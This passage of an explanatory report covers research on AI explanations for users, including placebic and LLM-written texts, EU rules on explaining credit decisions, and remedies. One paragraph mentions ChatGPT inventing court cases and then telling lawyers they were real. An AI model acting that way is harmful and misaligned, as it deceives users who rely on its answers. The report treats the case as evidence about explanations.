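None of the three groups read an empty rationale or one written for a different entry, so the experiment cannot show whether judges responded to the content of the rationales or just to having a page of reasons. The paper also suggests that rationales can create an illusion of explanatory depth, but its results measure the judges' decisions, not how well they thought they understood GPT-4.

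*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a large experiment from May 2026, seems to have found much the same on classification tasks. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *LLM narrative explanations don't boost human decision accuracy*, explanations made people rely on the AI more but did not make them significantly more accurate than its predictions alone. More persuasive explanations may also have made it harder for people to tell which predictions were right.

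## Deciding what to claim to end users

Suppose the bank has tested its letters and wants to tell customers or a regulator what they achieve. It could make any of the five claims below, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Commonest overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Users like the explanation | Higher satisfaction than with a placebic (empty) explanation | Presenting satisfaction as understanding |
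| Users feel they understand the system | Higher ratings of their own understanding than with no explanation or a placebic one | Leaving out the word "feel" |
| Users can predict the system | Better predictions for new cases than with no explanation or a random one | Crediting the explanation for what people worked out from common sense |
| Users catch the system's errors | Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs | Treating general distrust as skill at spotting errors |
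| The explanation shows the model's actual reasons | Tests on the model itself | Treating users' approval, or a pass on one check, as proof |

The bank needs separate evidence for each claim, because a stronger claim does not imply the weaker ones. A letter that is faithful to the model may be too technical for an applicant to follow, and a heatmap made without the classifier can still help someone notice a wrong label.

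Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure but the least informative. In the pension study by Shymanski and colleagues, people's satisfaction with the program had almost no correlation with their errors on the test (−0.07), so the bank could not use satisfaction ratings to find the customers who had misunderstood.

In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) suggests a harder test than the usual one for whether users can predict a system's behaviour. The user explains the system to someone who has never seen it, and the tester then questions that person. A loan officer who had only memorised a few cases would probably fail.

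Claims about catching errors need the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong outputs, because people who reject more of everything also reject more errors. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. Users who reject 10% of its outputs at random will catch 2 of the 20 errors and reject 8 correct outputs. If a strange explanation makes them reject 40% at random, they will catch 8 errors but also reject 32 correct outputs.

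No survey can show that an explanation gives the model's actual reasons. The model randomisation test can expose some explanations that ignore the model, but it misses random ones. The bank could also change only the fields that a letter cites and see whether the decision changes. Even then, it should avoid saying "the reasons" if it means "some of the reasons". Weller points out that a company can choose whichever of many faithful explanations suits it best. For example, a letter that cites low income may be accurate but omit that the applicant's postcode also affected the decision.

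### What a 2026 study of written explanations supports

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether a language model can help people with the charts that explanation methods produce. They showed 128 people charts for seven AI systems, built for tasks such as assessing credit risk, predicting heart attacks and looking for faults in circuit boards. Everyone saw all seven charts without an explanation and all seven with one written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the order of the two sets was random. After each chart, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the AI system works and whether they trusted its prediction.

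With the text, the average understanding rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and the average trust rating from 3.76 to 4.01. Neither increase is likely due to chance. Both ratings rose for all seven charts. An earlier round with 63 other people and an older model, GPT-4o, gave similar results.

The study had no control condition with an empty explanation, so a text with no information, or one about a different chart, might have raised the ratings just as much. It also had no objective test, such as asking participants to predict an output or find an error. Truss and colleagues suggest objective tests for future work and acknowledge that the text may have given people either a better understanding or an illusion of one.

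The evidence therefore supports only a narrow claim that users feel they understand. People rated their understanding about a third of a point higher when they saw a chart with GPT-5.6 Sol's text than when they saw the chart alone. A company could not use this result to claim that the content of the text caused the increase, that users understood the models better, or that the text gave the models' actual reasons. The text would be faithful only if the chart described the model correctly and the text described the chart correctly, and the study was not designed to test either condition.

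People may have trusted the system more because they read about accuracy improvements, even if the chart still meant nothing to them. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant accuracy improvements and to finish with how the chart helps real users. In its text about circuit boards, it wrote that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Higher ratings of understanding did account for almost all of the increase in trust in the statistical analysis (0.24 of 0.26 points), but people gave both ratings after the same chart and may have based them on one overall impression.

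Several details of the study add to the uncertainty. Participants saw both versions of each chart, so they could easily guess that the text was supposed to help. The effect on ratings of understanding also depended on which version they saw first. Of the 128 people, 53 failed at least one check of their attention or honesty, although the other 75 gave similar results. And 59% said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which suggests either that they were an unusual group of end users or that many misunderstood the question.

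People spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. The circuit-board text was about 200 words long. Participants may have skimmed texts like this, or the texts may have saved them time working out the charts.

Truss and colleagues recommend adding short texts to such charts and, when the stakes are high, using comprehension checks and error-detection tasks. The second recommendation deserves more weight, because their results don't show whether the texts inform people or just reassure them.

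### What European law asks for

The right to an explanation in Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is not binding, but the regulation's articles are. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

A bank can't avoid these rules just by buying its credit scores from another company. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a business relies heavily on it to decide whether to enter into a contract with someone (Mondaq, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

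The Court said more about the explanation itself on 27 February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to the judgment, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, she is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

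A random letter cannot meet that standard, because three fields chosen at random do not describe the principles the bank applied. A placebic letter fails because it gives the applicant nothing to understand or challenge. A plausible paragraph from a language model that had no access to the scoring system also fails, except by luck. Even a faithful explanation can fall short. The Court held that sending someone a complex formula is not enough, but that telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result may be.

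The law therefore requires the letter to be both accurate and intelligible. High ratings from applicants would be a poor defence, because the law does not require that they like the letter or feel that they understand it. In practice, though, a letter with a random explanation might go unchallenged for a long time, because the applicant has no way to check it against the system. She would have to suspect a problem and complain before an authority or court could look into it.

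Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It covers decisions that are based on the system's output and have a legal or similarly significant effect, even if a person also took part in them. Anyone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

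A placebic letter comes slightly closer to meeting this rule. "We refused the loan because the algorithm's result was negative" gives some information about the system's role. But it leaves out the main elements of the decision, and a random letter gets them wrong. If a loan officer made the final decision, those elements may include her own reasons as well as the factors behind the model's result, so a faithful account of the model might not be enough.

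The start date of Article 86 is open to argument. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most of its rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 then amended it to add what A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls fixed delays for high-risk obligations. For credit scoring and the other systems on the same list, those obligations now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, in a section on remedies, so one could argue that the August 2026 date still stands and the right already exists. One could also argue that a right concerning high-risk systems has little effect until the rules for those systems apply. The bank should prepare for the earlier date and treat December 2027 as the latest one. The GDPR rules apply in the meantime.

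### The dispute over empty explanations in products

Where the law does not require an explanation, a company might still be tempted to give an empty one. Weller warned in 2017 that companies could use such explanations to soothe users. He distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. When a bank explains a refusal so that the applicant can check and contest it, the applicant is both. When a company explains something so that users feel comfortable and keep using its product, the users are the audience, but the company benefits.

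His evidence was the copier experiment, but he cites only the success rates for small favours. For large favours, the empty reason had no effect. The warning is reasonable as a point about incentives, but the experiment does not show that an empty reason would soothe someone who has just been refused a loan.

*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) describes a more deliberate version of the same danger. A company that knew its users' psychological biases could design explanations to win unwarranted trust in its system. A specific but misleading explanation might work better than an empty one.

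Harm can also occur when no one intends to deceive. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots carrying food to stranded space explorers across a field of boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically but gave different explanations. One displayed only numbers, its estimates of how good each possible action was. The researchers did not label the numbers or say which action each belonged to.

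People with a background in AI voted this robot the least understandable, yet considered it more intelligent. They associated numbers with logical thinking, and some expected to be able to use them later. People without that background took their failure to understand the robot as a sign of its intelligence. The numbers were genuine, so the explanation was neither placebic nor random. It shows that an explanation can raise people's opinion of a system they admit they don't understand, so a company that measured only trust would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

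Others see legitimate uses for placebic text. Eiband and colleagues proposed it as a placeholder for new users. In the chess study, Shymanski and colleagues argue that it suits people who want a quick sanity check or have no use for technical detail, such as a patient who wants to know that a prescription treats her illness but not how the drug works chemically. They recommend informative explanations for important problems and for people who want to learn, and no explanation for people who already trust the system, such as passengers whose self-driving car takes the same detour every day.

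The point about detail is sound, but the example does not support placebic text. "This drug treats high blood pressure" is short but informative, because a patient with normal blood pressure could use it to catch a mistake. "We chose this drug because it is the best one for you" can't serve as a sanity check, because it would fit every prescription, including a wrong one.

The case for a placeholder is stronger, because a new app may have nothing specific to say. But users cannot tell a placeholder from a real explanation unless the app labels it. The app could instead display, "We don't know enough about you yet to explain this suggestion." None of the experiments described above compared such a message with a placebic one, so the honest message might lose the app some goodwill. The benefit of placebic text is also uncertain, since it did not reliably raise satisfaction in the chess and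 pension studies.

Placebic text is a useful comparison in experiments. In a product, it is hard to justify if the user may need to learn from the decision or contest it. For a meal suggestion, it may do little harm, but it doesn't benefit the user much.

### Remedies and their evidence

Testing people and showing them their scores before asking how well they understand seems to reduce a false sense of understanding. In the lending study by Chromik and colleagues, answering the test questions hardly changed people's ratings of their own understanding, but seeing their scores lowered those ratings.

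A rating given after feedback partly reflects how well someone did, so it is a poor way to compare explanations. In the pension study, people's ratings of the explanations correlated at −0.32 with their errors. Feedback may also make people more modest even when they did understand, so a lower rating is not always more accurate.

Testing first is therefore better suited to training than to research. A bank could have new loan officers predict some decisions and check the answers before they rely on the letters.

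Another remedy is to give users arguments for and against an answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) recommends this for chatbots, together with a disclaimer that the model cannot explain its own behaviour. Sarkar argues that a model's explanation is just more generated text, because the model has no access to the process that produced its first answer. Two New York lawyers were misled by such text when they asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented for them were real, and it replied that the cases were real.

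That disclaimer now looks too strong. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from recent models help to predict what those models will do, and help more than explanations from other models. "This may not be how I reached my answer" would fit the evidence better. Sarkar did not test the disclaimer, but supports it with research on related ideas, such as asking readers what they have understood so far.

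The evidence on two-sided arguments is also limited. In the experiment with exam problems, they did not clearly reduce the number of wrong answers people accepted. In most ratings, people also said the arguments had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, although the arguments did not describe that. The format may help people judge an answer and still leave them with a false idea of how the model reached it.

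Ehsan and Riedl recommend explanations that show their own gaps and make users stop and think, but they did not test the idea. In September 2026, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tested something close to it in *Explanation Navigator*. They first interviewed nine people about charts explaining a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. One chart was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one fact about her changed. All nine took the shape or steepness of a curve as a sign of how much that fact had contributed to the current score, which the curves do not show. Additional charts did not reliably correct the mistake, and some people read them as confirmation.

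The researchers then built a chatbot that responds to questions the chart cannot answer by explaining why and then providing another chart that can. In an online experiment, 316 people studied either the curves or a feature attribution. Some had only the chart and a short note, some had a limited chatbot that pointed out what the chart could not show, and some had the full version.

Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The chart did not contain the answer to six of these, so the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people got right.

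| Help while studying the chart | Feature attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also provides another chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

These improvements are large, and people showed them without help. The full chatbot also improved their answers to the questions that the chart could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. With the feature attribution, for example, the share of these questions answered correctly rose from 67.6% to 80.4%.

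Ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not change significantly. A company that relied on those ratings would have missed both the original misreadings and the improvement.

The experiment probably overstates how much the chatbot would help in a product. Participants had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants, and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people without a chatbot. The researchers had also told the chatbot about the misreadings they found in the interviews, and the test covered much the same ones. No group spent equal time with an ordinary chatbot, so some of the gain may come from extra practice.

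This guidance is still the best-supported of the three remedies, but it helps people read an explanation correctly without showing them whether the explanation is true. People could use the same guidance to read a chart of random numbers correctly and still learn nothing about the model.
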